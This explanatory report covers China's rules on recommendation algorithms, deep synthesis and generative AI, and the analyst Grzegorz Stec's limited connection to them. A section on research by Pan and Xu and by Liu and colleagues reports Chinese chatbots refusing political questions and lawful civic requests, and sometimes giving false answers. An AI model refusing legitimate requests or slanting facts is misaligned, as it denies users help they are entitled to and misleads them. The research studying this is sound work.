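# Grzegorz Stec and China's rules on algorithms and generative AI

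## Who Grzegorz Stec is and what he has written on China's AI rules

Grzegorz Stec, an analyst of relations between the European Union and China, heads the Brussels office of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Since 2022 China has brought into force three sets of binding rules, covering algorithms that determine what people see online, media that AI has generated or altered, and generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the lead agency for all three.

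There is no known article, interview or quotation in which Stec discusses these rules. He and his colleagues write the MERICS newsletter *Europe China 360°*. Its October, November and December 2023 issues contain nothing by him on the subject, though other issues may.

### Career and published work

According to his MERICS staff profile, Grzegorz Stec studies China's stance towards Europe and the EU's efforts to agree on a common China policy. He also follows China's dealings with individual member states, especially in Central and Eastern Europe, and examines Chinese foreign policy and "hybrid interference", meaning pressure short of open conflict, such as disinformation. The profile does not list AI among his fields.

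Before joining MERICS, he founded the EU-China Hub, a non-profit platform in Brussels, and co-founded a consultancy in Beijing that dealt with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. He has a master's degree in contemporary Chinese studies from Oxford, another in China studies from Peking University's Yenching Academy, and three bachelor's degrees from the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Politico put him on its 2023 "Power 40" list of policy influencers in Brussels.

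His publications match that profile. His opinion piece for the magazine The Wire China, *De-risking Macron's China Policy Debacle*, discusses whether the EU is as disunited on China as it looks. He and his colleague Nis Grünberg wrote a report on the role of Chinese think tanks under Xi Jinping, which MERICS published on 8 May 2024. In October 2024, the German edition of *China Essentials*, another MERICS newsletter, quoted him on the dispute over EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Stec thought China still wanted a negotiated settlement, and urged the EU to use its stronger bargaining position as the last large open market available to China. The same issue had an item on new Chinese rules for AI-generated content, but his comment was not about those rules.

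Stec shows his reasoning most fully in an article he wrote alone for *Europe China 360°* (Stec, 2023), published on 20 November 2023, less than three weeks before an EU-China summit in Beijing. The article is about what the Chinese leadership wanted from the summit and what the EU should ask for in return, rather than about AI rules.

Stec noted that the EU was struggling to put into practice "de-risking", its policy of reducing dangerous dependence on China without cutting ties. China's economy was also recovering more slowly than expected, which gave Beijing a reason to weaken the policy while it was still taking shape. From this he inferred that China would continue what he called "strategic stalling". It would use rhetoric and symbolic gestures, while giving up little, to prevent closer agreement between Europe and the United States on China and to keep the EU from limiting Chinese access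 to its single market and technology. He expected Chinese officials at the summit to present their country as a force for stability, criticise de-risking and offer dialogues in its place, and repeat assurances that China's economy was open.

He then turned to trust. Chinese officials had been telling Europeans that rebuilding "strategic trust" came first and could make de-risking unnecessary. Stec objected that Beijing had explained neither how the trust had broken down nor how to restore it. Trust of this kind, he argued, requires predictability, adherence to rules and proof through action. In his view the EU met that standard, since its measures did not single out countries and it complied with the rules of the World Trade Organization. China had fallen short of it, and he listed the reasons:

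- its disregard for the UN Charter after Russia's invasion of Ukraine;
- its disproportionate response to EU human rights sanctions in 2021;
- its economic coercion of Lithuania;
- its campaigns of information manipulation;
- its crackdown on international auditing and consulting firms.

The "rules" in this passage are those of international conduct and trade, so the passage is not a judgment on how China regulates algorithms.

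He therefore advised the EU to be wary of new dialogues and working groups without a clear objective, and to pursue achievable tactical or technical gains. He suggested seeking a more predictable business environment in China, given its new anti-espionage law and data-flow rules, along with joint work on debt restructuring, common standards for carbon and methane accounting, and market access where it did not conflict with de-risking.

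The data-flow rules are the closest the article comes to digital regulation. They govern what data companies may send out of China, and are separate from the rules on algorithms. Stec noted that the EU and China had already made progress on them at their High-level Digital Dialogue, held in Beijing in September 2023. He mentioned only the data flows, although the meeting's agenda also included AI and the regulation of platforms, according to *EU-China* (2023) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

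The summit of 7 December confirmed much of his scepticism. Chimits and Stec (2023), in *Europe China 360°*, found few major results and concluded that the relationship had little room to go beyond technical agreements and damage control. According to an unsigned report in the same issue, the two sides deferred clarification of China's cross-border data rules, one of the gains Stec had thought realistic, to further high-level talks. They did agree to discuss global AI standards, and China mentioned AI as an area for collaboration in its account of the meeting, but neither point concerns the rules that Chinese companies must follow at home.

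The rest of that December article, which Stec wrote with the MERICS analyst François Chimits, deals with the EU's own progress. The European Commission had gained new instruments, including one to deter economic coercion, and had opened five trade investigations into Chinese goods since June. But member states are responsible for national security, so the next steps needed their consent, and Stec and Chimits therefore expected Beijing to lobby national capitals. They also cited a survey of 180 companies by the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, in which 72 percent reported feeling the effects of de-risking. In the same survey, 80 percent planned to expand in the single market, which suggests the policy had not yet deterred many of them. A year later, Chimits and Stec (2024) argued in *Europe China 360°* that a more coherent response to China would be one of the incoming Commission's key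 tasks.

In the October 2023 issue of *Europe China 360°*, another colleague, Ghiretti (2023), discussed AI as one of four technologies that the Commission had chosen for a risk assessment, along with advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. She asked what Europe risks in its technology ties with other countries, and did not go into Chinese regulation.

### The AI research of his MERICS colleagues

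MERICS has published work on Chinese AI, but it was written by people other than Stec. Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang, Antonia Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap wrote *AI entanglements*, a November 2023 MERICS report on collaboration between Europe and China. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the report. They found that China and Europe were becoming more important to each other as AI research partners even as competition between them sharpened, and that European policymakers needed a better picture of the existing research and commercial ties before they could judge the risks.

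A later report, MERICS (2025), examined China's attempt to become self-reliant at every level of AI technology. American export controls had pushed Beijing to make "independent and controllable" AI a key objective, and the report considers what Europe could learn from the Chinese effort in its own pursuit of digital sovereignty. In March 2026, MERICS's AI commentaries still carried Arcesati's and Chang's bylines, on subjects such as Nvidia's H200 chips and whether Beijing's AI goals are realistic.

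None of this can be taken as Stec's opinion. MERICS (2023) states that authors alone are responsible for the views in its publications, so an argument by Arcesati or Chang is not an institutional position that Stec, as head of the Brussels office, can be assumed to share.

### The regulator, the three rules and their legal rank

The CAC is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. It released the first of the three rules in January 2022 jointly with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator, according to Inside Privacy's *China takes the lead on regulating novel technologies* (2022). Foreign researchers noticed the rules early. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI* described China as the first country with a regulatory structure for AI that extended to services like ChatGPT, and argued that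 Western regulators would benefit from talking to their Chinese counterparts about how it worked in practice.

The three rules have long official titles, and the short names below are the ones in use from here on.

| Short name | Subject | Public draft | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules | Algorithms that select or rank content for users of internet services | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
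| Deep synthesis rules | Text, images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Interim Measures | Generative AI services offered to the public in China | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes that the deep synthesis rules place duties on service providers, the firms that give them technical support, and users. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call the Interim Measures China's first binding regulation on generative AI. The measures do not cover research and development or company uses that do not serve the public directly.

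All three AI rules are binding, but none is a law in the strict Chinese sense. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its standing committee pass statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes, and ministries and agencies issue rules in their own fields, which rank lower still. Law.asia's *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects* places all three AI rules in this lowest group, as "departmental regulations", together with 2018 provisions on security assessments for online services that can sway public opinion. The Law on the Progress of Science and Technology, which underlies China's ethics reviews of research, is a statute. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* made the same distinction in July 2023, calling the Interim Measures "a binding national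 regulation, not a law".

Agency rules can take effect faster than laws because an agency can draft a rule, invite comments and issue the final text without waiting for the legislature. The recommendation rules went from public draft to legal force in about six months, the deep synthesis rules in just under a year, and the Interim Measures in about four months. A general AI law like the one the State Council put on its legislative plan in 2023 would have to go through the legislature, which takes longer.

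### Vertical and horizontal regulation

In *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) distinguished vertical regulation, which deals with one application of AI at a time, from horizontal regulation, in which one law covers nearly all of them. They called China's approach "fundamentally vertical" because officials pick out a particular use of algorithms and write rules for its deployment in particular contexts. The main horizontal example is the EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones.

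Both methods have drawbacks. A law that covers everything has to be general, so somebody else must fill in the technical detail. Europe delegates that work to expert standards bodies. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan recognized that this adds precision, but they warned that industry has historically driven the standards process and that governments and the public might struggle to get a meaningful say in it. A vertical rule can be specific from the start, but regulators need another one whenever a new technology arrives, and the rules begin to overlap. For instance, an app that lets the Chinese public make videos from written prompts falls under both the deep synthesis rules and the Interim Measures.

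The Chinese system is also not purely vertical. Certain providers must file details of their algorithms in a CAC registry that applies across the separate rules, so O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan treated the registry as a horizontal element. In a separate study of how China makes its AI policy, Sheehan traced the registry to the first two rules, which created and then amended it. The CAC could then reuse it for later technologies.

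Opinions on the method have been fairly favourable, even in Europe. The English edition of MERICS's *China Essentials* (2024) reported on the CAC's draft measures for AI-generated content, called them another move in China's "nimble stepwise regulation of AI", and suggested that this approach could even be a blueprint for Europe and the United States. Whether this judgement of the method holds up depends a good deal on what the rules are for, because a regulator can use the same procedure to react quickly to fraud or to speech the government dislikes.

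China has kept adding separate rules. By early 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed facial recognition among their targets, and Chinese experts and officials were debating whether to draft an overarching national law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' survey of the framework in 2026, lists measures on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, AI ethics and "anthropomorphic" services (AI that imitates a human companion). China still had no single instrument covering all of these areas.

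## What the three rules require and how they control content

### The recommendation rules

Sheehan traces China's first AI rule to the rise of Toutiao, a news app that picked stories for each reader by algorithm and so threatened the Communist Party's ability to set a single narrative and decide which stories people saw. The rule covers far more than news. Article 2, as translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches, and dispatch work or make decisions.

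Providers must promote approved content as well as remove illegal content. Under Article 6, they must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting material in line with official aims. Article 11 specifies where approved content should appear, including front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows, and requires that staff be able to intervene manually. Providers who find illegal information must stop it spreading, keep records and report it to the CAC (Article 9). News services need a licence and may carry news only from sources the state permits (Article 13).

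Article 14 forbids providers from hiding information, rigging search results or controlling trending topics to influence public opinion. Together with Article 11, this means that a company must adjust a trending list to suit official values but may not manipulate it for its own ends. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, writing about the August 2021 draft in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), saw the rules as extending control to which content people see first. Earlier rules dealt with removing content or supplying propaganda.

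The same rule gives users several rights. Providers must tell them that an algorithm is in use and explain its basic principles (Article 16). Providers must also offer either an option that does not use personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns recommendations off. Users must be able to choose or delete the tags that describe their interests (Article 17). Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University doubted, in the same DigiChina collection, that the tags would help much. She pointed out that on the video app Douyin, what a person watches and for how long matters at least as much as any explicit tag. That could leave users with only the off switch, which few would want on an app whose main attraction is its recommendations.

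Article 21 bans unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on a customer's habits. Paul Triolo, another contributor, traced the ban to platforms that had charged more to returning customers and to owners of expensive phones. Articles 18 to 20 protect minors from addictive recommendations, older people from fraud, and workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns. In the final text, the regulators added the article on older people and one against monopolistic conduct, but deleted the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

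Two further duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that can sway opinion or help people act together. The provider must carry out a security assessment (Article 27). It must also file its name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service (Article 24). On paper, the regulator checks only whether the filing documents are complete. If they are, it issues a filing number within 30 working days, and the provider displays the number on its site or app.

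### The deep synthesis rules

Face-swap videos prompted the second rule. According to Sheehan, Chinese technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". The definition in Article 23 covers speech, music, images, virtual scenes and question-and-answer dialogue, so it includes chatbots.

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, require two kinds of label. Providers must put a technical mark on everything their users generate or edit, in a form that does not interfere with use (Article 16). Where the result might confuse or mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that imitates a human writer, they must add a conspicuous label (Article 17). Nobody may remove or hide either kind (Article 18).

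A provider whose tool edits faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person concerned and to obtain that person's separate consent (Article 14), but it does not have to check that they did.

Identity checks are stricter. Providers must verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish (Article 9). They must also review both what users enter and what the system produces (Article 10). Together, these requirements make it possible to trace an unlawful request to a named person. If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must act to dispel the rumour, keep records and report it (Article 11). The rules do not define false information, so providers and regulators decide what counts as a rumour, which is a considerable power when the subject is a protest or an official's conduct.

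Article 15 requires security assessments for tools that generate or edit faces or voices, to address fraud and impersonation. It also requires them, for political reasons, for tools whose output might involve national security or "the nation's image".

### The Interim Measures and their softer final text

The third rule, the Interim Measures, applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research or internal use (Article 2). A bank that gives a model only to its own staff is therefore not covered, but a firm that sells access through a programming interface counts as a provider (Article 22).

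Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, requires both providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. It prohibits content such as incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, separatism, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". It also requires respect for privacy, reputation and intellectual property, and measures against discrimination.

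Under Article 9, a provider such as a chatbot company is responsible for its system's output as the producer of that content, unlike a social network, which hosts what other people write. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter (Article 14). Training data must come from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property, and using personal information requires consent or another legal ground (Article 7).

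The April 2023 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), was considerably stricter on companies than the final version.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Named within the scope | Exempt if there is no service to the public |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
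| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it | Effective measures to increase it |
| Security assessment and filing | All services, before they open to the public | Services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Real-name check | No such article |
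| Profiling of users from what they enter | Banned | No express ban |
| Fines of its own | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; penalties under other laws remain |

Most of these changes removed demands that no developer could meet. Language models sometimes produce false statements, so every chatbot would have breached a strict duty of truth. The political prohibitions changed little. Regulators dropped a vague clause on content that "may upset economic order or social order", but added bans on content that harms national security or the nation's image. Users gained little, since the ban on profiling disappeared and the deep synthesis rules still require chatbots to check users' identities.

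### One chatbot from training data to release

The Interim Measures do not explain how a company can show that a chatbot upholds core socialist values. In February 2024, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards set out a method in a technical document, TC260-003, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it and took effect on 1 November 2025. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), the organisations that drafted the new standard included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

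The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, and they closely follow the prohibited content in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. For testing, the standard turns the twelve core socialist values into a list of things a chatbot must not produce, and nothing in the list measures whether its answers promote values such as democracy.

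Suppose a company wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public. These are the main checks it would face:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
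| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A company first checks its data sources, which can be websites, commercial suppliers or open datasets. If a sample from a source shows too much prohibited content, the company must exclude the whole source, including its harmless content. The company then filters the rest with keywords, classification software and spot checks. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each type of discrimination.

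When the company next trains the model and corrects its behaviour, it must treat the safety of the answers as one of the main measures of their quality. It can fine-tune the model on examples that staff have labelled for safety, but a reviewer must approve each one. The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them monthly.

The two refusal tests each use at least 500 questions, one set that the chatbot must decline and another that it must answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects while avoiding the prohibited content, which favours answers close to the official account.

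A company completes a security assessment and filing before release. The 2024 document let a company assess itself or hire an outside body, and required at least three responsible managers to sign an in-house report. Article 17 of the Interim Measures omits the draft's wording about completing these steps before the service opens, but *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the steps as conditions of public release. After release, the company monitors what users type, suspends service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and assesses the model again after important updates.

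The current standard is looser than the 2024 version in some respects. The 2024 version required companies that build on another firm's model to choose one already filed with the authorities, and it barred training on information that China blocks online. The current requirements for providers include neither rule. The sample sizes and refusal percentages have moved to an appendix of reference methods, but the 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent mark for answers remain in the main text. CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

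### What Chinese chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The highest refusal rate for an American model was 2.8 percent.

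Some replies were wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8 percent of the time, which is within the American range, so the evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the evidence on refusals.

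Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the difference, but they tested two other explanations. If Chinese training data were mainly responsible, asking the questions in English should remove most of the gap, yet language mattered much less than where the developer was based. If Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious, they should also refuse harmless questions, but the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in a version from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. This fits the regulatory explanation, though ChatGLM's academic origins might also account for it.

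Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them much newer, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They first compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243) and disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

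Liu and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request was about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the Chinese version. General caution cannot explain why the answer changes with the place name. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising supported the government. These results match the rules' concern with "social mobilization", but the experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or company policy produced them.

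Training data probably plays some part, and it also affects models built outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of such bias in every model it examined. Fortune (2026), reporting on research into Chinese state propaganda in training data, also noted that the effects may extend beyond Chinese-built AI. China's chatbot rules therefore add to a slant that decades of censorship had already left in Chinese-language text.

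### Delivery workers and the case against a pure censorship reading

Articles 16 to 22 of the recommendation rules cover users' rights. Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and its history has little to do with speech. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, trace the requirement to a magazine investigation from September 2020.

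The magazine, *Renwu*, had interviewed dozens of drivers, company employees and academics. It reported that Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled almost 98 percent of food delivery, set such short delivery times that drivers sped and ran red lights to avoid fines. Some recommended routes led against traffic. The article gained more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month, and state media joined the criticism. Meituan responded by giving drivers eight minutes of flexible time. Ele.me let customers offer five extra minutes, which many people saw as passing the problem to the customer.

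In July 2021, the market regulator, the CAC and five other government bodies told platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" for deliveries with a "moderate" one. The draft recommendation rules, which included the clause on workers, followed a month later. Both companies then had to file their dispatch algorithms with the CAC. Meituan said in its filing that it shows the longest of four estimated delivery times, and an employee at one of the two companies confirmed that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. The pressure clearly altered what the companies built, but Sheehan and Du do not measure whether drivers' pay or accident rates improved.

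The government had begun a campaign against its largest technology companies in late 2020, so criticism of Meituan suited official aims. But when drivers tried to organise strikes, police detained them. Public anger could shape a rule when it did not conflict with the Party's priorities, but only as long as workers did not organise independently.

"Mainly censorship" therefore fairly describes the original purpose of the first rule, but it describes the rule as a whole poorly. It fits the deep synthesis rules less well than their political language suggests, because labels and the consent required to alter someone's face also protect people from fraud. It fits the generative AI rules best, because the duties to assess and file depend on whether a service can influence opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot's potential to give bad medical advice does not by itself trigger those duties.

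Like the content controls, the protections constrain companies but not the state. Creemers observed that the 2021 draft strengthened consumers and employees against companies but avoided strong enforceable rights against the state, and did not cover government bodies' own use of algorithms. A driver can complain to regulators about Meituan's algorithm under Article 30, but none of the three rules offers any recourse against the police who detained the strike organisers.

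## How the rules are enforced and what became of the AI law

### Filing, warnings and fines

Enforcement begins before a service reaches the public. A chatbot that can influence public opinion needs a filing number, which its provider applies for through the local CAC office. Officials dissatisfied with an application can delay the product without fining anyone.

The list of filed services is growing quickly. The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026), dated 20 November, put the total at 1,245 on 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. The total was 988 at the end of June, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service. Apps that call a model already on the list go through a lighter registration with the local office, which 955 had completed by the end of October, up from 598 in June. The CAC's notice does not give the number of refused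 or abandoned applications, so the totals are not enough to judge how strict the checks are.

Chinese lawyers disagree about what a filing is. In principle it is a notification, whereas a licence is a permission that the state can withhold. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *The Filing Duty of Algorithmic Recommendation Providers*, found that this uncertainty had hampered the filing system for recommendation algorithms, as had unclear limits on what companies must submit and poor arrangements for publishing it. The distinction matters because China's Administrative Licensing Law requires officials to give reasons for refusing a licence, lets the applicant challenge the refusal, and prevents ministries from creating new licences by agency rule. Liu would treat filing as a factual act of administration, without the legal effect of a permit.

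Once a service is running, the penalties rise in steps. Under Article 31 of the recommendation rules, which DigiChina has translated, regulators first warn a company, criticise it publicly and set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers regulators to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws do not apply, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. A fine of 100,000 yuan would be negligible for a large platform. A suspension would do far more damage, as would a fine for a serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law, which can reach 5 percent of annual turnover.

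Regulators often rely on these other laws. In September 2025 the cyber police found that a company selling AI training data had processed faces and other sensitive biometric data without the required privacy assessment. Local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the practice. *How Should Legislation Tackle the Problems of AI Governance?* (Zhong, 2026) reported the case in the prosecutors' newspaper *Procuratorate Daily*. In the same month the CAC had its Beijing office warn the social network Weibo and the video app Kuaishou and order them to fix their trending lists, which were full of celebrity gossip. The recommendation rules clearly cover trending lists, but according to China Daily the CAC acted under general rules on online content from 2020. A count of cases brought under the three AI rules would therefore understate how often regulators intervene in algorithms.

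### The campaign on recommendation algorithms

Chinese regulators also enforce through campaigns, in which several agencies pursue one list of targets for a fixed period. On 24 November 2024 the CAC began such a campaign with the three bodies that had issued the recommendation rules alongside it. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) listed the targets:

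- feeds so uniform that they trap users in "information cocoons";
- manipulation of trending topics;
- the pursuit of profit at the expense of delivery drivers and similar workers;
- higher prices for loyal customers.

Companies had to inspect themselves by the end of the year, and officials would evaluate the results in January, according to Fortune (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* gives 14 February 2025 as the closing date.

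The CAC reported on the outcome on 22 May 2025. Douyin had added a page where users could see what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and the shopping and social app Xiaohongshu had introduced a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also changed several features. But Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that a CAC official admitted some features worked poorly, much recommended content was of low quality, and feeds still fell short of what the public expected. The official called algorithm regulation a long-term task and promised regular inspections. The CAC's evidence of success was mostly a list of new features. A preference page helps only people who open it, and the agency did not report whether anyone's feed had become more varied.

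The campaign did make companies disclose more. Wang reports in *Platform Algorithms Move from "Black Box" to Transparency* that Douyin published an account of its algorithm for the first time in April 2025, and that Meituan promised to phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of that year.

In January 2026 the CAC followed up with a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithm practices in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping and travel. By May, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 further commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Several promised not to assign orders by a worker's sex, age or record of accepting jobs. Delivery platforms had allowed more flexible delivery times and largely abolished fines for lateness, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle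 service platforms* (2026), which relied on a CAC statement. This is a gain for drivers, though it came more than five years after the *Renwu* investigation. The CAC also admitted that some platforms corrected only selected problems or waited for competitors to act first.

### How strict is enforcement?

The law professor Angela Zhang argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules give the public little protection and mainly help the industry, though foreign commentators often describe them as holding back Chinese AI. In her account, Chinese officials and judges depend on the leadership and watch for changes in what it wants, so a new law can affect how they act by showing where policy is heading, even if nobody is punished under it. When the CAC replaced its severe draft on generative AI with a much milder text in July 2023, companies,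 investors and local officials could take this as encouragement.

Zhang also found little substance in many of the remaining duties. For example, providers must not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but the Interim Measures do not explain what counts as infringement. She thought the government had strong reasons to be lenient, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. A weak economy and American limits on chip exports added to those reasons. She expected Chinese companies to gain a short-term advantage over Western rivals, but saw a risk that regulation would fall behind until an accident happened.

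Zhang partly undercuts her own argument by noting that China was the only country to require a security assessment, in effect a licence, before such services could launch. That is a heavy demand, although it mostly concerns content. Her main examples are the Interim Measures and local laws that promote AI, and her argument is weaker for the recommendation rules. Drivers who no longer pay for late deliveries have gained something from regulation, even if it took a campaign. Her argument holds up better for chatbot users, because the final text dropped several of the draft's protections.

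Emmie Hine, a doctoral researcher writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, agreed that enforcement was lax but did not expect it to stay that way. In her view the rules give the Party a "hammer" for use against any company that threatens stability. Her precedent is China's antitrust law of 2008, which she describes as unenforced until the government turned it against technology companies in 2020. (Zhang's version is more cautious: regulators had acted against such companies before, but rarely and mildly.)

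Officials have also acted before specific rules existed. They had Toutiao removed from app stores in April 2018, almost four years before the recommendation rules took effect. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, two months before the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. Both cases, which Zhang recounts, support Hine's view that the Party's power extends beyond the written rules.

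However, Zhang notes that using that power in the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 unnerved investors and discouraged new consumer technology businesses, which gives the leadership a reason to prefer predictable procedures in ordinary times. Hine believed that regulators had unofficially relaxed the licensing of generative AI, so that companies seemingly needed only to file a security assessment. Whether or not they had, companies kept filing, as the CAC's growing list shows.

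Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, had already answered the argument that rules which the Party can ignore are "meaningless pieces of paper". He accepted that Xi Jinping and the Party have unchecked power, but argued that the requirements still bind companies and so change how they build their products, including those they export. The changes to delivery algorithms support his claim, as do the refusals of Chinese chatbots, though less conclusively. His claim about companies is compatible with Hine's claim about the Party.

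Stec cited the draft's requirement that output be "true and accurate", but the CAC softened it within days of his paper's publication. His prediction that regulators would keep reusing the algorithm registry has held up better, since filing is now the routine way to enter the Chinese market.

### The AI law since 2023

Sheehan also expected China to issue a "capstone" national AI law in the years ahead. The State Council had just announced, in its 2023 legislative plan, that it would submit a draft AI law to the legislature, as Tom Abram of the French Foundation for Strategic Research noted in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026).

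Legal scholars drafted their own AI laws without waiting for an official text. In August 2023, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required permits only for AI on a negative list of risky uses, and simple filing for the rest. In March 2024, a group led by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law proposed another, with extra duties for "critical" AI.

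The most recent draft came from Zhejiang University in October 2026. It covers questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is liable when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and how the victim of a face-swap video can gather evidence. Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law* (2026) thought it would protect users and also address businesses' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small companies. None of these drafts has official standing.

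The official project has moved slowly. The legislature's standing committee listed AI legislation only as a preliminary project in its 2025 plan, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found that some delegates keep proposing an AI law, but the committees that considered their proposals had no meaningful progress to report at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the standing committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).

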